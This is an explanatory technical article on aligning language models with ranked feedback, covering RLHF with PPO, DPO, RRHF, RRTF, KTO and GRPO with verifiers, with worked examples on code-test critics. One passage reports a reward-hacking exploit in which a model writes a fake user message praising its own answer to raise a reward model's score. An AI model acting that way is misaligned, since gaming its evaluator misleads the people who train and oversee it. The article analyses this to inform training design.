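# Aligning Language Models by Ranking: Feedback from Humans, Code Execution and Other Evaluators

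## How a language model learns from ranked answers

A large language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. It can then continue a document but often answers questions badly, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. In one family of post-training methods, the model produces several answers to the same request, a person or a program ranks them by quality, and training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

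The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people supply the comparisons. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) cites a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the primary reference for the idea. In that study, people compared short clips of software agents playing Atari games. Later methods get the ranking from a program that runs tests on generated code, or from a second language model.

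### The probability of a whole answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text it has written so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It produces an answer by picking a token, appending it and repeating the step. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns a situation into a probability distribution over actions, so the language model under training is called the policy, written π.

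Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a complete answer *y* to a prompt *x* as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The answer's probability is their product, 0.1, and its log-probability is the sum of their logs, −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. Real answers have hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the product would be too small for a computer to represent accurately. Each extra token adds a number that is zero or negative to the sum, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones. Some ranking methods divide the sum by the number of tokens to compare answers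 of different lengths more fairly.

The model can compute the probability it assigns to any text, including an answer that a person or another model wrote. Ranking methods depend on this because they can take an answer from any source, compute its probability under the current policy, and then raise or lower that probability.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Initial training raises the log-probability of existing documents. Lambert illustrates the limits of this with a model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and, instead of answering, continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list of such questions is a plausible document.

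Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this with the same loss function but different data. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to give those answers a higher log-probability. They usually leave the prompt out of the loss, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. Lambert puts the typical InstructGPT-era dataset at about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open model released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, was trained on about a million, most of them written by other models.

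Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of one particular answer, token by token, and affects other answers only as a side effect, so it has no way to mark an answer as bad. It also needs somebody to write the good answer. Comparisons are easier to provide, since a reader who could not write a good answer may still recognise the better of two. They also give the model information about what to avoid.

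### From choices to scores

Comparison data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other suggests saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it.

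A ranking of *K* answers can be split into *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI's researchers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent. The researchers then kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses.

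A pair records a choice, while reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden positive strength *p* and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* at *i*'s share of the combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score *r* gives the form that the field uses:

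$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference in scores, or $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ for short.

The probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change these probabilities, so a score of zero has no special meaning, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

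Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula from a model of how a judge chooses between answers. Each answer has a true reward, the judge perceives that reward plus some random noise, and the judge picks the answer that looks better. If the noise is independent across answers and follows a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. This model is a strong simplification because it has one scale of quality and treats every departure from that scale as noise. It therefore represents two groups of readers with opposite tastes as a single indecisive reader. Lambert calls the formula an approximation that often works well, which seems a fair explanation of its popularity.

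### The reward model and PPO

Classical RLHF uses these choices to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and an answer. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

which is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the other (0.13 for a lead of two points) and large when it has them the wrong way round (2.13 for a deficit of two points). According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

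After that, training can continue without people. The policy writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy. For InstructGPT this algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which estimates how much better or worse each token turned out than expected and raises or lowers its probability accordingly. The expectation comes from a second trained network, the value network, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO is called "proximal" because it discourages large updates. Once an update has moved a token's probability in the desired direction by more than a set margin, such as 20%, moving it further does not improve the objective that PPO maximizes.

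A second brake acts over the whole run. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and the constant β sets how much it costs. This objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Take two answers that the reference model finds equally probable, with rewards one point apart. With β at 1, the optimal policy produces the better one 2.7 times as often; with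 β at 0.1, about 22,000 times as often. An answer to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

The KL penalty is used because the reward model only approximates what people want and was trained on a limited range of text. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, describe a crude exploit in which a model can write the user's next message itself and have this imaginary user declare the answer harmless and helpful, which raises the reward model's score. In their evaluation, they cut off outputs where the imaginary user's message begins. A KL penalty lowers the total reward for such outputs if the reference model rarely produces them, but the reward model still scores them highly.

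PPO in its standard form holds four models in memory (policy, value network, reward model and reference model) and has many settings to tune. Much of the work since 2023 has been an attempt to get the same result with simpler methods.

### What "reward-free" means

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) divides alignment methods into reward-based and reward-free. Reward-based methods, of which PPO is the main example, fit a reward model and then optimise against it. Reward-free methods, including Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), RRHF ("Rank Responses to align Human Feedback") and Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), train the policy directly on preference pairs or rankings. RRHF, for instance, penalises the policy whenever it assigns a higher probability to a worse answer than to a better one.

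The label is convenient but it hides two things.

RRHF, a leading example of a reward-free method, still needs somebody or something to rank the answers. Its own definition says the scorer "can be a human or a neural network". In the main experiments, Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt from the model, in most settings added the two that came with the dataset, and ranked them with an existing reward model trained on human preferences. RRHF does without the value network and the reference model, and it uses only the order of the scores, not their size. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) prefers the terms "reward-model-free" and "reward-model-based", and counts a method as reward-model-based if a reward model generates its feedback. By that definition, training with the RRHF loss is reward-model-based when a reward model ranks the answers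 and reward-model-free when people do, which suggests that the distinction describes a training set-up better than it describes a loss.

The other is that DPO contains a reward, only not as a separate network. The exact solution above gives the best policy for a given reward, and it also works backwards. For any policy one can ask which reward would have made that policy optimal, and the answer is

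$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + C(x)$$

where *C* depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so *C* cancels, and DPO can put this expression where the reward model used to be. If training has doubled the probability of one answer relative to the reference model and halved that of another, the first has an implicit reward higher by β log 4, or about 1.39β. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, reward modelling does not disappear completely under DPO; the policy's log-ratio does the job.

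### Rewards without a reward model

Some tasks don't need a learned reward model because a program can check the answer. Xu and colleagues already note that reward modelling is unnecessary when the ground-truth reward is known. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the program's check as the reward. The name comes from the Tülu 3 project in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with its reasoning model R1. A verifier compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs generated code against tests, and typically returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. An algorithm such as PPO or Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then trains the policy on these rewards. GRPO scores each answer against the average of its group.

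RLVR uses a numerical reward, which DPO and RRHF do not need, but it lacks the learned reward model that classical RLHF needs. It therefore does not fully fit either side of the 2024 division.

| Method | What the policy update uses | Learned reward model | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | A score for each answer | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Preference pairs | No, but an implicit reward | No |
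| RRHF | The order of several answers | Optional, as the source of the order | No |
| RLVR with GRPO | A verifier's score, relative to the group | No | No |

Developers often combine verifiable rewards with preference-based reward models. The final training stage of DeepSeek's R1 used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for everything else. Lambert also reports that the KL penalty has become less common since the shift to RLVR, and that many reasoning projects switch it off.

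### Two meanings of "critic"

In reinforcement learning, "critic" is an old name for the value network. In an actor-critic method such as PPO, the actor is the policy, and the critic predicts the reward an unfinished answer will receive. It learns to do this from rewards that come from elsewhere, so it provides no independent measure of whether an answer is good.

From here on, "critic" has a different and broader sense. It means whatever judges the model's answers, whether a person, a test suite or another model. The value network is not a critic in this sense. The literature uses the term inconsistently. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), the critic is a model, trained alongside the policy, that ranks candidate programs before anything runs them, and the executor runs the tests. The paper compares its system with a "critic-free" RLVR baseline, which still has a critic in the broader sense because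 it learns from verifiable rewards.

An objective is critic-agnostic if it has the same form whichever critic supplied the ranking. This does not make the critics interchangeable, as a small example shows.

### Four programs and their critics

Suppose the policy writes four programs in response to a prompt for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers.

- Program A is correct and readable.
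- Program B is correct but hard to read, with everything packed into one dense line.
- Program C sorts the list and returns the middle element. This is right for lists of odd length. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, where the median is 2.5.
- Program D crashes on every input because of a misspelt variable name.

The first critic is an executor, a program that runs code against tests and reports the result. If the tests contain only lists of odd length, A, B and C all pass and D fails. A stronger test suite adds lists of even length whose two middle numbers differ. C fails these tests, so it ranks below A and B. C still ranks above D if the reward is the share of tests passed, but the two tie at zero if a program must pass every test to earn any reward.

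The second evaluator, a human reader, ranks the four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst. B is correct but unpleasant to maintain, C needs a small fix, and D does not run.

| Critic | Order | Pairs with a clear winner, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test suite | A = B = C > D | 3 |
| Stronger suite, all or nothing | A = B > C = D | 4 |
| Stronger suite, share of tests passed | A = B > C > D | 5 |
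| Human reader | A > B > C > D | 6 |

The third critic is a model judge, a language model instructed to score or compare answers. It may rank the answers in any of these orders. Much depends on whether its instructions mention readability and allow ties, and on whether the model works out from the code what happens to a list of even length.

No test suite can separate A from B, because the two programs return the same results. That may be fine if the developer only wants working code. The tie between A and C under the weak suite is worse, because it gives a critic-agnostic objective no information that would favour the correct program over the faulty one.

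## The ranking objectives and what they require of a critic

Once a critic has ordered programs A to D, training must turn that order into changes in the policy's probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives a common description of how most of these methods do this. For each answer, they take the gradient of its log-probability (the change in parameters that raises it fastest) and multiply it by a coefficient. The update is the sum of these products. A positive coefficient makes the answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1. Ranking objectives compute it from the critic's verdicts, and they differ a good deal in how much of a verdict they use.

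For the worked examples, suppose the policy gives the four programs these average log-probabilities per token:

| Program | Quality | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and readable | −0.9 |
| B | Correct but dense | −0.7 |
| C | Wrong on lists of even length | −0.6 |
| D | Crashes on every input | −1.1 |

The policy currently favours C, which is faulty.

### RRHF

Yuan and colleagues published RRHF in April 2023. It gives each answer a score under the policy, the log-probability divided by the number of tokens:

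$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

The critic supplies a score $r_i$ for each answer, and the ranking loss adds up the violations of the critic's order:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

This is a hinge loss. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the policy already scores the better answer higher, and otherwise it adds the difference between the two scores.

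The weak test suite only ranks D below the other three programs. The policy already scores D lowest, so the ranking loss is 0. The stronger suite also ranks C below A and B. The policy scores C above A by 0.3 and above B by 0.1, so the loss is 0.4. The loss is the same whether the suite ties C with D or ranks C above D, because the policy already scores C above D. The human reader also prefers A to B. The policy scores B above A by 0.2, so the loss rises to 0.6.

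The coefficients are also simple. Each misordered pair pushes the better answer up and the worse one down equally, regardless of the size of the mistake. Under the human order, A is in two misordered pairs and moves up in both. B is pushed up in its pair with C and down in its pair with A, so the two pushes cancel. C moves down twice, and D does not move.

An earlier ranking loss for text summarisation also required a margin: the policy had to score a better answer above a worse one by a set amount for each place between them in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues left the margin out because they got good results without it and tuning it takes time. Without the margin, the loss is the same whether the better answer leads by 0.001 or by 1.

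RRHF has a second term, which imitates the answer with the highest score:

$$L_{\text{ft}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i',t} \mid x, y_{i',<t}), \qquad i' = \arg\max_i r_i$$

The total loss is the unweighted sum of the ranking loss and the imitation loss. Yuan and colleagues got worse preliminary results when they multiplied the ranking loss by 10 and by 100. In the paper's formulas, the imitation term is summed over tokens while the ranking term is averaged, so the imitation term makes up most of the loss on long answers unless the code averages it too. With only one answer per prompt, there is nothing to rank, so only the imitation term remains and RRHF becomes supervised fine-tuning.

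A weak critic can actively harm training through the imitation term. Under the weak tests, A, B and C tie for first place, and the definition has no rule for choosing among them. If the code happens to pick C, training teaches the model to imitate C, which fails on lists of even length, even though the ranking loss is 0.

RRHF uses only the order of the critic's scores, so replacing scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 with 0, 1, 2, 1000 changes neither term of its loss. The critic therefore needs no calibrated scale, and its scores need not be comparable between prompts. It only has to rank the answers to each prompt correctly, including the top one.

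### RRTF

*PanGu-Coder2* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, July 2023) adapted RRHF to code. Its method, RRTF ("Rank Responses to align Test&Teacher Feedback"), ranks responses using two critics, an executor and a fixed assumption that a teacher (a stronger model or a human expert) writes better code than the student (the model in training).

The procedure starts by sampling programs from student and teachers at various temperatures, all before training. An executor then sorts each program into one of four outcomes, from worst to best: it does not compile, it crashes while running, it passes some of the tests, or it passes all of them. Each outcome carries a higher score than the one below it. Training uses pairs that consist of a teacher's answer and a student's answer. The ranking loss, rearranged slightly, is

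$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_{\text{tea}} > r_{\text{stu}}} (r_{\text{tea}} - r_{\text{stu}})\,\max(0,\; p_{\text{stu}} - p_{\text{tea}})$$

This is RRHF's hinge loss multiplied by the gap between the two scores. A second term imitates the teacher's answer.

RRTF requires someone to decide how much worse a partial pass is than a full one, and that decision changes the training. Shen and colleagues describe the scores only as running from low to high, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the four outcomes score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the teacher wrote A, and the student wrote C. Under the stronger tests, A passes fully and scores 3, while C passes partially and scores 2. If the policy prefers C by 0.3, the loss is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. If a full pass scores 10 instead of 3, the order of the outcomes is the same, but the gap grows to 8 and the loss to 2.4.

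When both programs have the same outcome, the teacher's program always ranks higher. The loss formula gives no weight to a pair with equal scores, so this rule affects the ranking term only if it also gives the teacher's program a slightly higher score. The imitation term trains the student to copy the teacher's program either way. When the teacher's program scores lower than the student's, Shen and colleagues drop the data.

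If the roles are reversed, so that the teacher wrote C and the student wrote A, both programs pass the weak tests, the tie goes to C, and the student learns to copy a faulty program in place of its own correct one. The stronger tests prevent this by catching the fault and removing the pair, but the student still isn't rewarded for A. RRTF therefore suits a student that is clearly weaker than its teachers and helps little once the student has caught up.

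### DPO and its derivation

Neither of these losses contains a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the KL-penalised objective of classical RLHF and keeps the penalty inside the loss. The derivation depends on the exact solution to that objective, which takes a few lines to prove.

For one prompt, write the reward as $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and put it under the same logarithm as the penalty:

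$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right] = -\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$, the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ over all answers, does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

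This solution is hard to use directly because nobody can sum over all possible answers. DPO avoids the sum by putting the policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. It then chooses the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

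with an average over the preference pairs.

Training starts from the reference model, where both log-ratios are zero, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, regardless of which answer the model found more probable. DPO therefore trains even on pairs the policy already orders correctly, which RRHF would skip. Suppose the critic prefers A to C, and training has raised the total log-probability of A by 2 and lowered that of C by 3. With β at 0.1, the gap in implicit reward is 0.5 and the loss has fallen to 0.47.

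The coefficient on the preferred answer is $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{gap})$, and the coefficient on the rejected answer is its negative. In the example, the coefficient on the preferred answer has fallen from 0.5β to 0.38β. It would approach β if the implicit reward scored the rejected answer far above the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

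DPO also has a form for complete rankings. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best answer, then the best of those remaining, and so on.

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

When the policy's log-ratios replace the rewards, the human ranking A, B, C, D has probability 1/24 at the start of training, which gives a loss of 3.18. The ranking model cannot represent ties.

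The DPO loss suits a critic that sometimes gives different verdicts on the same pair of answers. If people prefer A to C in 70% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so training has a natural stopping point. A code executor returns the same verdict every time, which makes the preference rate 100%. No finite gap then minimises the loss, so the gap keeps growing until the developer ends the run, and the penalty in the original objective no longer limits it.

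The loss also depends only on the difference between A and C. Raising A by 2 and lowering C by 3 gives the same loss as lowering A by 2 and C by 7. In the second case both answers become less probable, and since probabilities add up to one, some other answer, which the critic may never have seen, must become more probable.

### What minimises the DPO loss

Xu and colleagues formalise this worry in a theorem. It states that, for a given preference dataset, every policy that results from fitting a reward model to the data and then using PPO to maximise the penalised reward also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss do not result from that procedure.

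If PPO perfectly maximises its objective using the reward model with the lowest loss, the resulting policy also minimises the DPO loss. The proof relies on the fact that every policy has an implicit reward, and the policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of that implicit reward. No policy can therefore have a DPO loss lower than the loss of the best reward model. The exact solution to PPO's objective turns the best reward model into a policy whose implicit reward predicts the same preferences, so this policy reaches the minimum. This holds even when the policy exploits an error in the reward model, so DPO does not protect against such errors.

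Xu and colleagues give a counterexample for the rest of the claim. It has three possible answers and a single preference pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy from a reward model and PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability *a* and $y_2$ probability *b*, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero whenever *b* is zero and *a* is positive. A policy that answers $y_3$ nine times out of ten and $y_1$ otherwise therefore has the same loss as one that always answers $y_1$, even though nobody judged $y_3$. PPO cannot produce this policy, because the exact solution gives $y_3$ a multiple of its reference probability, which is zero.

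The result depends heavily on that zero, but a real language model gives every answer some probability, however small. When no probability is zero, every policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the best policy for its own implicit reward, and that reward fits the data as well as any other. If the reward model can be any function, the two sets of policies are the same. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and β is 0.1. PPO would make $y_3$ nine times as probable as $y_1$ if the reward model scored $y_3$ 0.84 higher than $y_1$. A dataset that does not include $y_3$ cannot rule out that reward model.

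So for ordinary language models, the theorem is best read as a warning about answers missing from the data. In practice, the methods differ in how they treat those answers. PPO samples new answers during training and applies the KL penalty to them, while DPO computes its loss only on the answers in the dataset. Xu and colleagues tested this in a toy setting with eight prompts and eight possible answers. For one answer that the data did not cover, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated such answers, but PPO kept their probability low.

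Other theoretical work shows more precisely how DPO depends on coverage. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that DPO recovers the right probability ratios for answers the data-collecting policy can produce, but that its solution can be arbitrary for all others. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) builds on the three-answer example and proves that DPO has no performance guarantee without "global coverage", which roughly means data that reaches every answer a policy might give.

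Even global coverage may not be enough. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example, also with three answers, in which the policy is too restricted to represent every distribution. Whether DPO improves the policy then depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. It does if comparisons of the first two answers far outnumber the rest, but with other proportions it makes the policy worse, even with unlimited data.

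PPO is not the safer choice in general. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that RLHF outperforms DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy class is limited, and gives a case in which DPO never moves away from the reference model. It also gives a case in which an expressive reward model overfits and DPO does better.

Even correct verdicts from a critic may be of little use to DPO if the answers it judged cover the possible answers poorly. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers should not use DPO on such preference data. They suggest running it online instead, so that the critic keeps judging new answers from the current policy. This costs much less with a code executor than with human judges.

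### KTO

All the objectives so far compare answers to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, and each answer can belong to a different prompt. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) took the idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

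In KTO the outcome is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, and the reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between them:

$$r_\theta = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad z_0 = \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))\big) & \text{if the answer is bad}\end{cases}$$

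The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the weights of good and bad answers, respectively. With both at 1, every answer starts with a loss of 0.5. Suppose $z_0$ is 0.5, β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probabilities of answers A and C by 2 each. The loss falls to 0.46 for A, which has a good label, and rises to 0.54 for C, which has a bad one.

The reference point $z_0$ serves some of the same purpose as the rejected answer in DPO. If training makes a good answer more likely in a blunt way that also makes many other answers more likely, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. They acknowledge that this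 estimate is biased, and they treat $z_0$ as a constant when they compute the gradient.

The coefficient on an answer is largest when its log-ratio equals $z_0$ and shrinks towards zero in both directions. KTO therefore barely trains the policy on answers it has already learned or on answers where it strongly contradicts the label. DPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs the policy gets most wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that neglecting answers where the policy contradicts the label helps when the label is a mistake and hurts when the label is right but hard to learn.

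KTO doesn't require the critic to compare answers, which suits a thumbs-up button or a test suite. But the critic has to judge every answer as good or bad in absolute terms, and a reader who can say which of two answers is better may not know where to draw the line. Ethayarajh and colleagues convert preference pairs by labeling every winner good and every loser bad, an assumption they call naive. For example, when the human ranking of the four programs is split into six pairs, A is labeled good three times and D bad three times, but B is labeled good twice and bad once, although B is correct. For numerical ratings, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold and giving more weight to extreme scores.

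Binary labels are often unbalanced, since a hard programming task may produce ten failures for each success. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the good answers together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With ten failures per success and $\lambda_U$ at 1, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. They add that the bad answers may need more total weight than the good ones in tasks where avoiding bad answers matters more, such as preventing toxic text.

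### GRPO with a verifier

GRPO samples a group of *G* answers to one prompt, obtains a reward for each, and standardises the rewards within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage. The same number applies to every token of the answer. GRPO then maximises a clipped objective like PPO's:

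$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\,\text{KL}_{i,t}\Big]$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, ε limits the size of an update, and the last term estimates the KL divergence from the reference model.

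DeepSeek's original version sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula, but with rewards of 1 or 0 from a verifier.

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so programs with the rarer result get larger advantages in absolute value. Suppose two programs out of eight pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing program gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one program passes, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. If seven pass, each gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

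With a binary verifier it makes no difference whether a pass is worth 1 or 10, because standardising removes the unit. Graded scores are another matter. Here are the advantages for the four programs under several scoring schemes:

| Scores for A, B, C, D | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (weak tests) | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (stronger tests, all or nothing) | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
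| 1, 1, 0.5, 0 (C passes half the tests) | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 1, 1, 0.9, 0 (C passes nine tenths) | +0.65 | +0.42 | −1.72 |

The last two rows rank the programs in the same order, and RRHF has a ranking loss of 0.4 for both. But GRPO makes C less probable in one case and more probable in the other. A test suite with many lists of odd length and few of even length is enough to reverse the effect on C. A developer who rewards the share of tests passed therefore changes the reward function whenever they add a test, probably without thinking of it that way.

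Verifiers for mathematics can have the same feature. Zeng and colleagues cite a reproduction of DeepSeek's R1 that gives 1 point for correct formatting and −1 for incorrect formatting, plus 2 points for a right answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for one that the program cannot read. A correctly formatted wrong answer therefore scores −0.5, while an incorrectly formatted, unreadable one scores −3. In a group that contains both and no right answers, the correctly formatted wrong answer has a positive advantage. This may be a sensible way to teach the format early in training, but it rewards more than correctness.

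### What each objective accepts and discards

| Objective | What the critic supplies | Tied answers | What the loss discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | An order of several answers | No ranking loss between them; any of those tied for first place may become the one to imitate | Size of the gaps; absolute quality |
| RRTF | Graded scores for a teacher's and a student's answer | The teacher's answer wins | Cases where the student did better; absolute quality |
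| DPO | Preference pairs | Form no pair | Size of the gap within a pair; absolute quality |
| KTO | A good or bad label for each answer | Get the same label | Order among the good answers and among the bad ones |
| GRPO | A number for each answer in a group | Get the same advantage | The group's average reward and spread |

Only KTO retains some information about absolute quality. The other objectives treat four excellent programs the same as four poor ones if the critic ranks both sets in the same order or gives them the same pattern of scores.

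### From test results to training data

An executor returns a pass or fail result for each program, so a developer who wants to use DPO has to build the pairs. If *m* out of *K* programs pass, pairing every pass with every failure gives *m*(*K* − *m*) pairs. With eight programs, two passes give 12 pairs and four give 16. Developers often keep fewer. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, sampled eight programs per problem and kept at most one that passed and one that failed.

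Xu and colleagues sampled five programs for each problem in APPS, a set of competitive programming tasks, and used the tests to mark them as correct or incorrect. For many problems none of the five was correct, so they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. For CodeContests, a harder set, they built the DPO pairs from correct and incorrect programs that came with the data. Such pairs have reliable labels, but they are off-policy and again have the coverage problem, because they compare programs that the policy might never write.

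A verdict on a whole program also doesn't show which part is wrong. Program C sorts its list correctly and fails only at choosing the middle, but DPO, KTO and GRPO apply a failing verdict to every token. Nechnech and colleagues split programs into functions and test each one separately, so that the correct parts of a failing program keep a good label. In a training set of 6,573 programs generated by the model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, they also counted 1,428 conflicts in which a program passed the dataset's tests although one of its functions failed its own tests. Some of these conflicts may come from errors in the function tests, which another model wrote.

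The most information is lost when a prompt's programs all pass or all fail. DPO then has no pairs to train on, so the prompt drops out unless the developer adds a solution from elsewhere. In GRPO, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty still acts on the policy. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

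RRHF's ranking loss is zero too, but its imitation term still trains the model to copy one of the programs. This is fine if all of them are right, but if all of them are wrong, it makes a wrong program more probable. RRTF has the same weakness when the teacher and student fail in the same way, since its filter removes only the cases where the teacher did worse.

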